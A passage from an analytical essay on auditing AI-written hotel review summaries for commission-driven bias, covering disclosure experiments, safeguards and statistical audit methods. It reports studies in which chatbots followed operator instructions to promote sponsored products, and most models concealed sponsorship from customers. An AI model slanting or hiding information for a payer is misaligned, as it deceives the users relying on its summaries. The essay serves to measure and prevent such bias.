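Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, concluded that people don't discount biased advice enough and that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate more. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read the advice, saw the jars for about 10 seconds from three feet away and made their own estimates.

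Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one group where advisers had this conflict, estimators saw a note disclosing it in large type under the advice.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
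| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators moved further from the advice after the warning, but not far enough to offset the added exaggeration. The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, but only because people tend to undervalue coins in a jar. Individual estimates were further off.

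Cain and his co-authors repeated the test with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the reader to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Sah repeated the main study in 2019 and again found more biased advice with disclosure. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this replication as successful. Like the original team, Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on the accuracy of the people who received the advice.

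Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, particularly when advisers can build a reputation or recipients can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own findings, but the point matters for summaries because readers can rarely prove that an omission was deliberate.

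Nobody has tested whether disclosure would make AI summaries more biased in the same way. A model that didn't know about the notice couldn't react to it, but the product managers who choose the prompt might react if they felt that a notice about commission had given readers fair warning.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how people respond when an AI system discloses sponsorship in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding "Sponsored" labels and a warning to the chatbot lowered its figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

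The experiment also included a chatbot that showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Of its users, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, which was not clearly more than with the search page. Keeping the promotion out of the text protected people far better than labeling it did. A hotel site that must sell promotion therefore has a good reason to sell labeled positions and keep promotion out of its summaries.

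Specific disclosures work better than a general AI label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the chatbot as AI made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When people could read its instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points. This supports publishing the system prompt, though a hotel site would have to put the relevant line next to the summary, since few readers would look for it on another page.

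A tool called DISARM marks manipulative passages during a conversation and explains the chatbot's hidden incentives. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested it on 488 people getting advice from a chatbot with a harmful secret goal. Those who saw the warnings shifted 78% less toward that goal. In earlier interviews, people had read short tags under the messages but rarely used a detailed side panel. A deployer is unlikely to flag its own flattery this way, but an independent browser tool might.

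General warnings seem to change people's opinion of an AI system more than its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this result from a study of 2,610 people who used a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A warning may even reassure some readers. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) suggests that people may take an adviser's openness about a conflict as a sign of honesty.

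Disclosure also does less to protect readers from omissions. A reader who knows that a hotel pays the site can be suspicious of the word "spotless", but can't guess that the summary left out 30 reports of food poisoning. Disclosure is more useful when it gives the deployer a reason to remove the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments showing that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict altogether. A hotel site can't easily give up commission, but it can stop treating hotels differently when they pay more, and say so in its disclosure.

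### Objections

A platform might argue that it doesn't need these safeguards because readers will leave if its summaries mislead them. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, offers some support. In their version of the coin experiment, clients rated their advisers with stars and could choose between advisers in later rounds. An adviser earned $0.75 for each client who chose them and $0.50 more if that client picked a particular jar. Advisers didn't favor that jar without disclosure, but with disclosure they valued it about 52 cents higher when it earned them the bonus.

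Deck and Tracy caution that reputation may have worked because the bonus was small compared with the fee for being chosen, and because clients learned something about the jar they had rejected. A traveler never finds out what the other hotel would have been like. A booking site's money comes from hotels, so losing a large hotel client may hurt it more than disappointing a few guests. Reputation is probably better at preventing obvious falsehoods than omissions.

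Another objection is that separating the summary team from sales wastes useful knowledge. An account manager may know that a hotel has replaced its moldy bathrooms, while the reviews still describe the old ones. The site could use this information without giving it to the summarizer by letting every hotel post a dated statement, labeled as coming from the hotel, next to the summary. Readers could then judge the claim for themselves.

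Small platforms may say that they can't afford these safeguards, but the checking work shrinks with the number of hotels listed. Suppose a site with 8,000 hotels has to check serious complaints at 3% of them each month and receives 300 correction requests. At 10 minutes per hotel and 15 minutes per request, the work takes 115 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. At the same rates, a site with 200 hotels would need about three hours. Leaving commission data out of the prompt takes almost no work at any size. Separating sales from summaries is harder in a company of five people, where the same person may handle both. Such a company could use a fixed prompt that several sites share and that none can change alone.

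Finally, using another company's model doesn't by itself make a platform's summaries independent. The vendor doesn't choose the reviews, write the prompt or decide which version to release, and the platform pays it, much as issuers pay rating agencies. In the flight experiments, most models from outside vendors followed the booking site's instruction to favor sponsors. A vendor provides independence only if its contract lets it refuse biased instructions and its model reliably refuses them.

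### A design for a mid-sized hotel site

A hypothetical site lists 8,000 hotels, has 150 employees, and charges commissions of 12% to 20%. It can't run a national pool, but it can adopt most of the other safeguards. It starts by dividing its data.

| Who | What they hold | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and finance | Contracts, commission rates and advertising accounts | See or edit unpublished summaries |
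| Summary team | Prompts, drafts, and reviews with codes in place of hotel names | See what any hotel pays |
| Data steward, in the legal department | The key that links codes to hotels and payments | Change prompts or summaries |
| Outside auditor | Access to all of the above, including the log | Take other work from the site |

The codes prevent casual favoritism, but an employee on the summary team who wanted to favor a hotel could still, with some effort, identify it by searching the public site for one of its reviews.

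Before each release, the data steward picks 500 hotels, with equal numbers from the low, middle and high commission bands. The summary team generates old and new versions of each summary, and trained raters compare both with the reviews. The new version must contain no more errors than the old one and report at least 95% of the serious complaints that meet the threshold. The steward then checks whether the new version favors the high-commission hotels and tells the team only whether it passed, so that the team doesn't learn who pays more.

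The head of the summary team, the head of guest support and an outside member nominated by a consumer organization must all approve the release of the new version, and none of them sees its booking figures. The sales director can object in writing, and the objection goes into the log. In an emergency, such as when a summary falsely accuses a named employee of a crime, a duty manager can hide the text for up to 72 hours. The site publishes how often this happens.

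The summary on each hotel page includes this notice: "Hotels pay us 12% to 20% commission. The system that wrote this summary has no data on how much this hotel pays." If serious complaints meet the threshold, a separate line gives the number, such as "30 of 400 recent reviews report illness", with a link to those reviews. A public page contains the full prompt, the selection rules, the model version and the log of changes. Every three months, the site adds to that page how many corrections hotels and guests each requested and how many it granted to each group.

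Suppose a hotel that pays 20% complains that its summary mentions illness. Its account manager can only point it to the public form. An analyst, who sees a code instead of the hotel's name, checks whether the 30 reports of illness are genuine and recent. If they are, the line stays, and the hotel can post a statement about its new kitchen procedures. If the analyst finds that 28 came from accounts linked to a competitor, the platform removes the line and logs the reason.

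The site and several others of similar size pay into a fund for the yearly audit, and the consumer organization picks an auditor at random. The auditor's fee is fixed, and a second auditor repeats a fifth of the checks, as in Gujarat. The sites would have to create this fund themselves.

The site's owner could still abolish these safeguards after a bad quarter. To make that harder to do quietly, the site's agreement with the consumer organization lets the outside member say publicly that the site has overruled or dismissed them.

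## Measuring whether a summary is kinder than its sources

An auditor can't tell whether a hotel site's summaries are too favorable just by checking their facts. A fact-checker looks for reviews that support each sentence, and a misleading summary can pass that test. As Nordqvist points out, a digest made entirely of genuine praise is unbalanced if it consistently leaves out credible warnings.

Wording can also mislead. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example using two summaries of a BBC article. In the human-written one, a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat on sale as burgers and sausages in South Africa. In the language model's, a growing scandal over meat products had hit the country. Both can fit the facts, but the model's version sounds more alarming.

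### What to measure

An auditor can start by splitting the reviews and the summary into separate judgments, such as "the staff were friendly" or "the Wi-Fi was slow". With tone again measured as the percentage of judgments that are favorable, the tone gap is

G = T_summary − T_reviews,

where T is the tone of each text. A positive gap means that the summary is kinder than its sources.

*Severe-complaint recall* is the share of serious complaints in the reviews that the summary reports:

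R = serious complaints the summary reports / serious complaints in the reviews.

The auditor should decide which complaints count as serious, such as those about illness, assault or theft, before seeing any summaries. A complaint counts as reported only if a reader could learn from the summary what went wrong. "Lapses" in service, Tripadvisor's wording for a hotel with reports of sexual harassment, would not count as reporting the harassment.

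Order matters because a reader may stop early. A simple measure is

O = words before the first fault / total words,

which is 0 if the summary opens with a fault. If it mentions no faults, the auditor sets O to 1.

Space compares how much room the faults get:

S = share of the summary's words about faults − share of the reviews' words about faults.

To measure softened wording, raters score each fault from 1 (a minor annoyance) to 5 (a danger to health or safety), once as the reviews describe it and once as the summary does. The softening score is the average difference:

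W = (1/m) × Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ).

Here m is the number of faults the summary mentions, rᵢ is the severity of fault i in the reviews, and sᵢ is its severity in the summary. A summary that mentions no faults can't be scored.

### Two accurate summaries of one hotel

Suppose a beach hotel has 200 reviews that contain 800 judgments. Of these, 600 are favorable: 180 about the beach, 160 about the staff, 140 about the rooms and 120 about the food. The other 200 are complaints: 80 about slow Wi-Fi, 60 about waiting at check-in, 46 about noise and 14 about falling ill. The tone of the reviews is therefore 75. Suppose also that the complaints take up 30% of the reviews' words.

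Here are two possible summaries, each 20 words long:

- **A:** "Guests love the beach and praise the friendly staff. Many enjoy the varied buffet, though some find the Wi-Fi slow."
- **B:** "Fourteen guests report falling ill during their stay. Most reviewers love the beach, the friendly staff and the varied buffet."

Every statement in both is true. Each contains three favorable judgments and one complaint.

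| Measure | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 75 | 75 |
| Tone gap | 0 | 0 |
| Severe-complaint recall | 0% | 100% |
| Order (words before the first fault) | 0.70 | 0 |
| Space, compared with the reviews | 0 points | +10 points |
| Softening | 0 | 0 |

Summary A matches the reviews exactly on tone and space, so an auditor who used only those measures would prefer it to B. Only recall shows that A leaves out all 14 reports of illness.

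Average tone would not reveal this omission even in a much longer summary. If a summarizer dropped the 14 illness reports and repeated the other 786 judgments, average tone would rise only from 75 to 76.3.

Recall also doesn't detect when a summary mentions a problem but understates it. Suppose B began instead with "A few guests mention stomach trouble after meals." Its tone would still be 75 and its recall 100%, because the sentence does report the illness. But if raters scored the illness as 5 in the reviews and 3 in this sentence, the softening score would rise from 0 to 2.

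The auditor also has to choose whether to count individual complaints or kinds of complaint. If two more guests had reported thefts, B would cover 14 of 16 serious complaints (88%) but only one of two kinds. Counting individual complaints can hide the omission of a rare kind, so it makes sense to publish both figures.

The tone gap is unreliable for a single short summary. Without its remark about the Wi-Fi, Summary A's tone would rise from 75 to 100. If a summarizer picked four judgments at random from these reviews, the standard deviation of the tone would be about 22 points. The standard deviation of the average tone of 500 such summaries would be about one point. The tone gap is therefore better for comparing large groups of hotels, while recall can reveal a problem at a single hotel.

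### Summaries change the tone even when nobody pays

Language models change the tone of texts without any commercial motive, so an auditor shouldn't assume that an honest summarizer has a tone gap of zero. Alessa and colleagues measured how often this happens as

φ = summaries with a different label from their source / all summaries.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, which were positive, neutral and negative. In the first version of the study, from July 2025, the label changed in 14.5% to 16% of Amazon review summaries for three of the four models, and in 34.5% for the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini.

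The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries from the first three models and 21.2% of those from Phi-3-mini. Overall, 23.8% of Phi-3-mini's summaries were harsher than the review and 10.7% were kinder. On a site with a summarizer like that, a client whose summaries had no tone gap would be treated better than most businesses.

Alessa and colleagues also tested two newer open models, both from 2025. The label changed more often with these, in 26.5% of summaries by Google's Gemma-3-27B and 27.8% by Qwen3-4B. No comparable figure seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026.

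Some of the measured change may come from the judge's errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' own star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabeled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries independently, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time even if no summary had changed the tone, which is about the rate measured for the three better models. The judge probably makes similar mistakes on a review and its summary, which would make the labels differ less often, but the study doesn't show by how much.

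On the three-label scale, a positive review can also only change to neutral or negative, so a set of mostly positive reviews will tend to produce harsher summaries. The reviews were unusually long, averaging about 2,180 tokens, and each summary covered one review instead of 200.

Counting every change equally can make a method that suppresses criticism look better. Of the remedies that Alessa and colleagues highlight for Llama-3-8B on Amazon reviews, the one with the lowest rate of changed labels (13.6%, down from 14.5%) made negative words less likely. An auditor looking for client bias should therefore report kinder and harsher changes separately.

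Participants in the study said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original review. But the researchers had deliberately chosen summaries with extreme changes in framing, according to UC San Diego. Ordinary summaries would probably have a smaller effect.

Another peer reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that people can't write summaries on the scale that companies generate them with language models, so the important question is whether the models' bias is acceptable. For measuring client bias, other businesses on the same site are a more useful comparison than human writers.

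Pastorino and Moosavi did compare AI summaries with human ones. They examined 15,499 one-sentence AI summaries of BBC articles. The 27 systems ranged from early models such as GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. A summary counted as framed if it steered readers toward a particular interpretation through emphasis, omission or wording. Human writers framed 31% of summaries about health and science and about 53% of those about politics. Many of the larger models did so more often than the human writers in both areas.

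Models fine-tuned on human-written summaries from the same collection framed less often than their base versions, so the baseline depends on training as well as topic. These systems are also old. Framing can make a subject sound better or worse. The word "scandal" in the meat example made the story sound worse, but a hotel that pays the platform would want to sound better.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which studied editing rather than summarizing, found that models' revisions of argumentative essays increased positive sentiment by 37% to 54% and negative sentiment by 24% to 38%. Human revisions changed the emotional language very little. An auditor who counted only positive words would have wrongly concluded that the models just made the essays more cheerful.

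### Scoring thousands of summaries

People can't read every summary on a large site along with its reviews, so an auditor would need an LLM judge. Before using one, the auditor should ask trained raters to score a few hundred summaries, then check whether the judge's scores agree with theirs. Some raters should read the reviews in full, because a judge that misses a serious complaint in the reviews will also miss its omission from the summary.

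Neither the people nor the judge should see the hotel's name. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), a paper on media bias, cites an experiment in which models scored the tone of otherwise identical phrases differently depending on which political target they mentioned. A judge might similarly read "simple rooms" as a criticism of a luxury brand but not of a hostel.

Simple agreement between the judge and the human raters can be misleading when the problem is rare. Suppose a person and a judge each flag 10 of 100 summaries as softened, but only five are the same. They agree on 90 summaries, including 85 that neither flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

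κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. This gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Pastorino and Moosavi used a jury of three OpenAI models that decided by majority vote, and compared it with expert labels for 320 summaries. The kappa was 0.616. They then used the experts' labels to correct the jury's results. Experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries the jury had cleared. If the jury labels a share q of summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

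0.778q + 0.163(1 − q).

A jury rate of 40% becomes about 41%, and a rate of 60% becomes about 53%. A 20-point difference between two groups of summaries therefore shrinks to about 12 points.

This correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes for clients and non-clients. If it misreads reviews of luxury hotels more often, and luxury hotels pay more commission, the corrected figures could show client bias where there is none or hide real bias. The human-labeled sample should include enough clients and non-clients to check the judge on each group separately.

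### How a judge can get the rate wrong

An automated judge can also fail without producing an error message. Maier and colleagues found three such failures when they rebuilt the flight experiment from its published description.

A 64-token limit on the judge's answer led to a measurement of 4.7% instead of about 65%. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, used all 64 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the software recorded every case as "unclear". Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens fixed the problem.

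Several tested models put their reply in a data field meant for reasoning. The software read the usual field, stored an empty reply and never sent it to the judge, so the researchers undercounted how often these models mentioned the sponsor's flight.

The remaining fault affected disclosure. The judge was shown the model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and counted this as telling the customer about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. On a hotel site, a judge shown the summarizer's notes could similarly credit a summary with an illness warning that appeared only in the notes.

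Different judges can still give different results after such faults are fixed. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges. GPT-4o counted a sponsored recommendation in 47% of them, gpt-oss-120b in 65% and GPT-4o-mini in 71%. The results for replies to customers who had asked for the cheaper flight are below, as shares of all replies.

| What the judges looked for | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Kappa between pairs of judges |
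|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the sponsor's flight | 43% | 47% | 42% | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Described it more favorably | 33% | 45% | 23% | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| Concealed the sponsorship | 5% | 34% | 33% | 0.14 to 0.56 |

The judges agreed well on whether a reply mentioned the flight, but much less on whether it favored the flight. Severe-complaint recall is more like the first task, because a summary either mentions illness or doesn't, while tone and softening are more like the second and need more human checking. An auditor should also use the same judge throughout, since switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini could nearly double the measured rate of favorable descriptions.

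Large effects can remain when the judge changes. When customers asked for a neutral table of flights, the average rate of sponsored recommendations for the ten open-weight models was between 1% and 2% with all three judges.

Newer judges have fewer of the known weaknesses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. To separate bias from chance, they sent each original question twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed anyway. If a judge changes 9% of its verdicts when the answers swap places and 4% when nothing changes, the order accounts for five percentage points. The order hardly affected the verdicts of the 2026 language models.

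Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each possible verdict instead of text. These cost 37 times less, which would appeal to a site with millions of summaries. But rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Guests often write angrily about illness, so an auditor should test such a judge on calm and angry versions of the same complaint. The effect may be smaller when the judge only has to identify a complaint.

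### Frequency or severity

Summary A is fair if a summary should mirror how often guests mention each topic, but unfair if serious problems deserve extra weight. More accurate scoring can't settle which standard is right. *OpinioRAG* (2025), a system for summarizing reviews, prompts its model for the "most important and frequently mentioned aspects" but doesn't specify which should take priority when importance and frequency conflict.

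The argument for judging summaries by frequency is that the site doesn't have to decide what matters. Anyone can count mentions and check the result, and one furious guest can't dominate the summary. Illness accounts for 14 of the 800 judgments about the beach hotel, or 1.75%. A summary that chose four judgments in proportion to how often they appear would mention illness about 7% of the time. By this standard, Summary B is unfair to the hotel because a quarter of the summary's judgments are about illness.

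The argument for weighting problems by severity is that people use summaries to make decisions, and a rare problem can matter more than a common one. Suppose slow Wi-Fi is as bad for a guest as losing $10, and falling ill is as bad as losing $1,000. If 40% of guests have slow Wi-Fi and 7% fall ill, the average loss per guest is $4 from the Wi-Fi and $70 from illness. A summary that mentions only the Wi-Fi therefore leaves out the more useful warning.

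That calculation assumes reviewers are typical guests. If the 200 reviews came from 4,000 guests and everyone who fell ill wrote one, the true rate of illness would be 0.35% and its average cost would be $3.50, slightly less than the Wi-Fi's. The summary should therefore use "14 of 200 reviews" rather than "7% of guests".

The mix of reviewers can also change over time. Nordqvist describes a study estimating that new reviews fell by 27.5% after Tripadvisor introduced AI summaries in Singapore, with a larger drop among highly rated reviews. If satisfied guests stop writing, complaints make up a larger share of the reviews even if the hotel stays the same.

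Severity also depends on the reader. Noise is a nuisance to most people but may ruin a light sleeper's trip. A site that ranks complaints by severity has to make these judgments for everyone, and a client could lobby it to treat complaints of stomach trouble as minor.

Models probably won't give rare complaints extra weight unless someone tells them to. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had models summarize 1,000 opinions on public questions from people in the US. Every model represented people less well if they thought they held a minority view. The opinions were about policy, so the result may not fully apply to reports of illness.

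The case for severity is stronger for health and safety, because readers can check an unnecessary warning against the reviews but have little reason to look if they see no warning. Frequency is a reasonable standard for ordinary matters such as Wi-Fi and breakfast. The design for a mid-sized site allows for both standards because it has a separate line for serious complaints.

Whatever standard a site uses, it should set that standard before scoring any summaries and apply it to every hotel. Otherwise it could judge clients by frequency and other hotels by severity, and Summary A would pass for a client but fail for any other hotel.

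## Testing whether payment explains the difference

Suppose a hotel site's summaries have an average tone gap of 6 points for clients and 2 points for other hotels. The site may be favoring its clients, but better hotels may be more likely to become clients, and good reviews can widen the gap on their own. If a summarizer reports only common themes, a hotel with 90% favorable reviews may have no complaint common enough to include, so its summary would be entirely favorable and its gap would be 10 points. A hotel with 60% favorable reviews would have several common complaints, and its summary might match its reviews exactly.

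Fake reviews are another possible explanation. Hotels that pay for promotion on the site may also be more likely to buy reviews. Zhai and Ching found that such reviews made Amazon's summaries more favorable relative to the star ratings.

An auditor can compare hotels with similar ratings, but the hotels may still differ in ways that ratings don't capture. The four tests below better isolate the effect of payment. No published study appears to have run them on summaries of paying businesses, so their designs come mostly from finance and from research on other decisions by language models.

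### Hiding or swapping the name

A human analyst who has rated a client can't rate it again without knowing who it is. A language model normally starts afresh on each run, so an auditor can generate the same summary again with the hotel's identity and client status hidden. This is a *masked rerun*, and it has five steps:

1. Save the reviews, the system prompt, the model version and the settings behind a published summary.
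2. Generate the summary again with nothing changed.
3. Replace the hotel's name, address and partner badge with neutral placeholders, and generate it once more.
4. Remove any names from both summaries and have raters score them without knowing which is which.
5. Subtract the masked score from the unmasked one.

The auditor should also test the effect of hiding the names of hotels that aren't clients. A model may describe a famous chain more warmly because the name appeared often in its training data, and this would happen whether or not the chain pays. Payment is a likely explanation only if hiding the name lowers the scores of clients more than those of comparable non-clients.

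A name swap replaces a hotel's name with another hotel's rather than a placeholder, so the text still reads naturally. Suppose hotel A is a client and hotel B is not. The summary of A's reviews scores 78 for tone under A's name and 74 under B's. The summary of B's reviews scores 73 under A's name and 69 under B's. Using A's name instead of B's raises the score by 4 points with either set of reviews. The two hotels should be of the same type, because the mismatch between a hostel's reviews and a luxury hotel's name would itself affect the summary.

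Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, used swaps of this kind on 11 models. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and finance, and changed one detail in each that they considered irrelevant to the decision. They then calculated the flip rate:

flip rate = cases in which the decision changed / all cases.

Models sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons, so the researchers also tested 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. About 5% of those decisions flipped, and the researchers used that rate as the baseline.

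Changing a person's name or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, which is below the baseline. Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8% on average, barely above the baseline, but 22.6% in finance. One model recommended buying a company's shares when a JP Morgan analyst had praised them, but only holding them when the praise came from an investor's blog. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since an analyst's credentials can be evidence of the quality of the advice. A test of client status avoids this problem because a hotel's payments are not evidence of what its guests wrote.

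One part of the design needs fixing before anyone reuses it. To test whether a specific swap matters more than a random edit, Basu and Chakraborty also replaced random words 20 times in each case. They counted a case as a win if the specific swap flipped the decision and the random edits flipped it less often on average, and they required wins in more than 55% of cases. But a case can't be a win unless the specific swap flips the decision, so a model with a 22.6% flip rate could never pass. Comparing the flip rate for specific swaps directly with the rate for random edits would work better.

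A hotel summary doesn't make a yes-or-no decision that could change, so the auditor would compare tone, severe-complaint recall and the other measures. It also helps to hide the hotel's name and its client status separately, which would show whether the model responds to the brand, to the partner badge or only to the two together. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of stock analysts' reports, uses the same design. It has a model score each report in four versions: unmasked, with the company hidden, with the analyst's target price hidden, and with both hidden.

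### When the model recognizes the hotel anyway

A description can identify a business without naming it. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested this with company news in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*. They removed names, people and dates from 400 sets of news items, then had models pick the right company from four of similar size in the same industry. A guess based only on how much news each company usually gets would be right 28% of the time. The commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, and an open model called Laya was right in 32%.

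A hotel with a rooftop pool beside the Colosseum would be just as easy to recognize. An auditor can run the same four-way test on masked hotel reviews and report the masked rerun's results separately for the hotels the model failed to identify. But recognizing a hotel doesn't prove that the model favors it. In the finance study, restoring the names didn't improve the predictions of the model that recognized companies most often.

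Heavier masking, such as replacing names or paraphrasing a text, can remove real information along with the identity, according to *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025). If "two minutes from the Colosseum" becomes "near a landmark", the masked summary may sound less attractive for reasons unrelated to payment. Substituting other names keeps the text more natural but still distorts the meaning somewhat, according to *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025).

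The auditor should run the test in the deployer's real system, with full sets of reviews. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preferences in language models, cautions that results from short prompts can fail to predict how a model behaves in realistic use.

### Before and after a contract

If payment changes summaries, a hotel's summary should become more favorable after the hotel signs a contract. The auditor can compare hotels that signed with similar hotels that didn't, much as Jiang and colleagues used Moody's ratings as a benchmark to study S&P's switch to charging issuers.

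Suppose the average tone gap rose from 2 points to 7 at hotels that signed the contract, and from 1 to 3 at hotels that paid nothing. The gap rose by 2 points even without payment, perhaps because the site had switched to a new model. Subtracting those 2 points from the signers' 5-point rise gives an estimated contract effect of 3 points.

A regression does the same calculation for many hotels that signed at different times:

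G_it = a_i + b_t + β·C_it + γ·X_it + e_it.

- G_it is the tone gap of hotel i in month t.
- a_i is a constant for each hotel, which absorbs lasting differences such as location or luxury.
- b_t is a constant for each month, which absorbs changes that affect every hotel, such as a new prompt.
- C_it is 1 if the hotel has a contract that month and 0 if it doesn't.
- β is the estimated effect of the contract on the tone gap.
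- X_it stands for things that change over time at a single hotel, such as its number of reviews and their average rating, and γ is their effect.
- e_it is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The auditor should calculate the tone gap from all of a hotel's reviews, not only those the summarizer selected. Otherwise a deployer could select flattering reviews for its clients and still show no gap.

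The estimate is credible only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the contracts. The auditor can check whether their tone gaps moved together in the months before signing. If the signers' gap was already rising, something other than the contracts was probably raising it. Hotels may also sign just after a renovation, when the reviews are improving but the summary still reflects older ones. This lag would lower the tone gap and could hide favoritism.

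The result is stronger if the gap also shrinks after hotels stop paying, provided the site updates their summaries, and grows more at hotels that agree to pay more. On a site like Booking.com, where every hotel pays, only payment size can be compared.

Comparing each newly signed hotel with hotels that haven't signed yet is safer than comparing it with hotels that signed earlier, because the effect of the earlier contracts may still be growing. A hotel's monthly summaries also resemble each other, so the auditor shouldn't treat 24 months of its data as 24 independent observations.

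### Checking against what happened to guests

An auditor can check summaries against refunds, complaints and early departures, just as researchers check credit ratings against defaults. The auditor should compare hotels whose summaries are equally favorable. Suppose 5% of stays at hotels that pay the platform lead to a complaint within 90 days, compared with 4% at the others. The paying hotels' summaries would then be more favorable than their guests' experience justified. Baghai and Becker applied the same reasoning to rating agencies' consulting clients.

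This test doesn't require anyone to judge what a fair summary would contain. It can also expose a problem in the reviews themselves, such as fake praise from a client, which comparing the summary with the reviews would miss. But fake praise would produce the same result even if the deployer had favored no one, so the test can't identify the cause.

Complaint rates can mislead in other ways too. Clients may attract guests who expect more, and a flattering summary can raise expectations further. The deployer may also handle complaints about clients differently. If it refunds guests quickly to protect a large hotel chain, the chain will have more refunds, and if it discourages refunds, the chain will have fewer. The deployer has less influence over complaints to a credit card company or a health authority, but these are rarer.

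### A second summarizer

The auditor can give all of a hotel's reviews to a summarizer that has no financial link to the hotel and compare the results. A different model will have its own habits, so the useful figure is

B = (D_c − I_c) − (D_n − I_n),

where D is the average tone of the deployer's summaries, I is that of the independent ones, and the subscripts c and n stand for clients and non-clients.

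If the deployer's summaries average 78 for clients and 74 for other hotels, and the independent ones average 74 and 73, then B = 4 − 1 = 3 points. The deployer's summaries are more favorable than the independent ones to both groups, but by 3 points more for clients.

The second model could have its own brand preferences. Using several models from different companies and hiding the hotels' names reduce this risk. If the second summarizer runs on the same model as the deployer's, that model's favoritism could appear in both sets of summaries and cancel out when they are compared.

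If every hotel on a site pays, there are no non-clients from which to calculate D_n and I_n. The comparison can still show that the site's summaries are unusually favorable, but it cannot show that payment is the reason.

### How many summaries to compare

A small average difference is easy to miss because summaries vary so much. For a paired test such as the masked rerun, the number of hotels needed is roughly

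n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. With z₁ = 1.96, the test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. With z₂ = 0.84, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power).

Suppose the auditor measures tone from 0 to 1 and wants to detect a difference of 0.05, or 5 points on the scale used so far. With a standard deviation of 0.5,

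n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.05² = 7.84 × 100 = 784 pairs.

Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many pairs, or 3,136. Comparing the effect of masking on clients with its effect on non-clients would also take a larger sample, because both averages are uncertain. At the same standard deviation, the auditor would need 1,568 hotels in each group.

The same model can write different summaries from identical inputs. Generating several summaries per hotel and averaging their scores reduces this noise. Suppose 0.20 of the 0.25 (0.5²) variance in the calculation above comes from random variation between runs, and 0.05 from real differences between hotels. With five runs of each version, the variance falls to 0.05 + 0.20/5 = 0.09, and the auditor needs about 282 hotels instead of 784. But the total number of summaries rises from 1,568 to about 2,820, so repetition makes sense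 mainly when a site has few clients.

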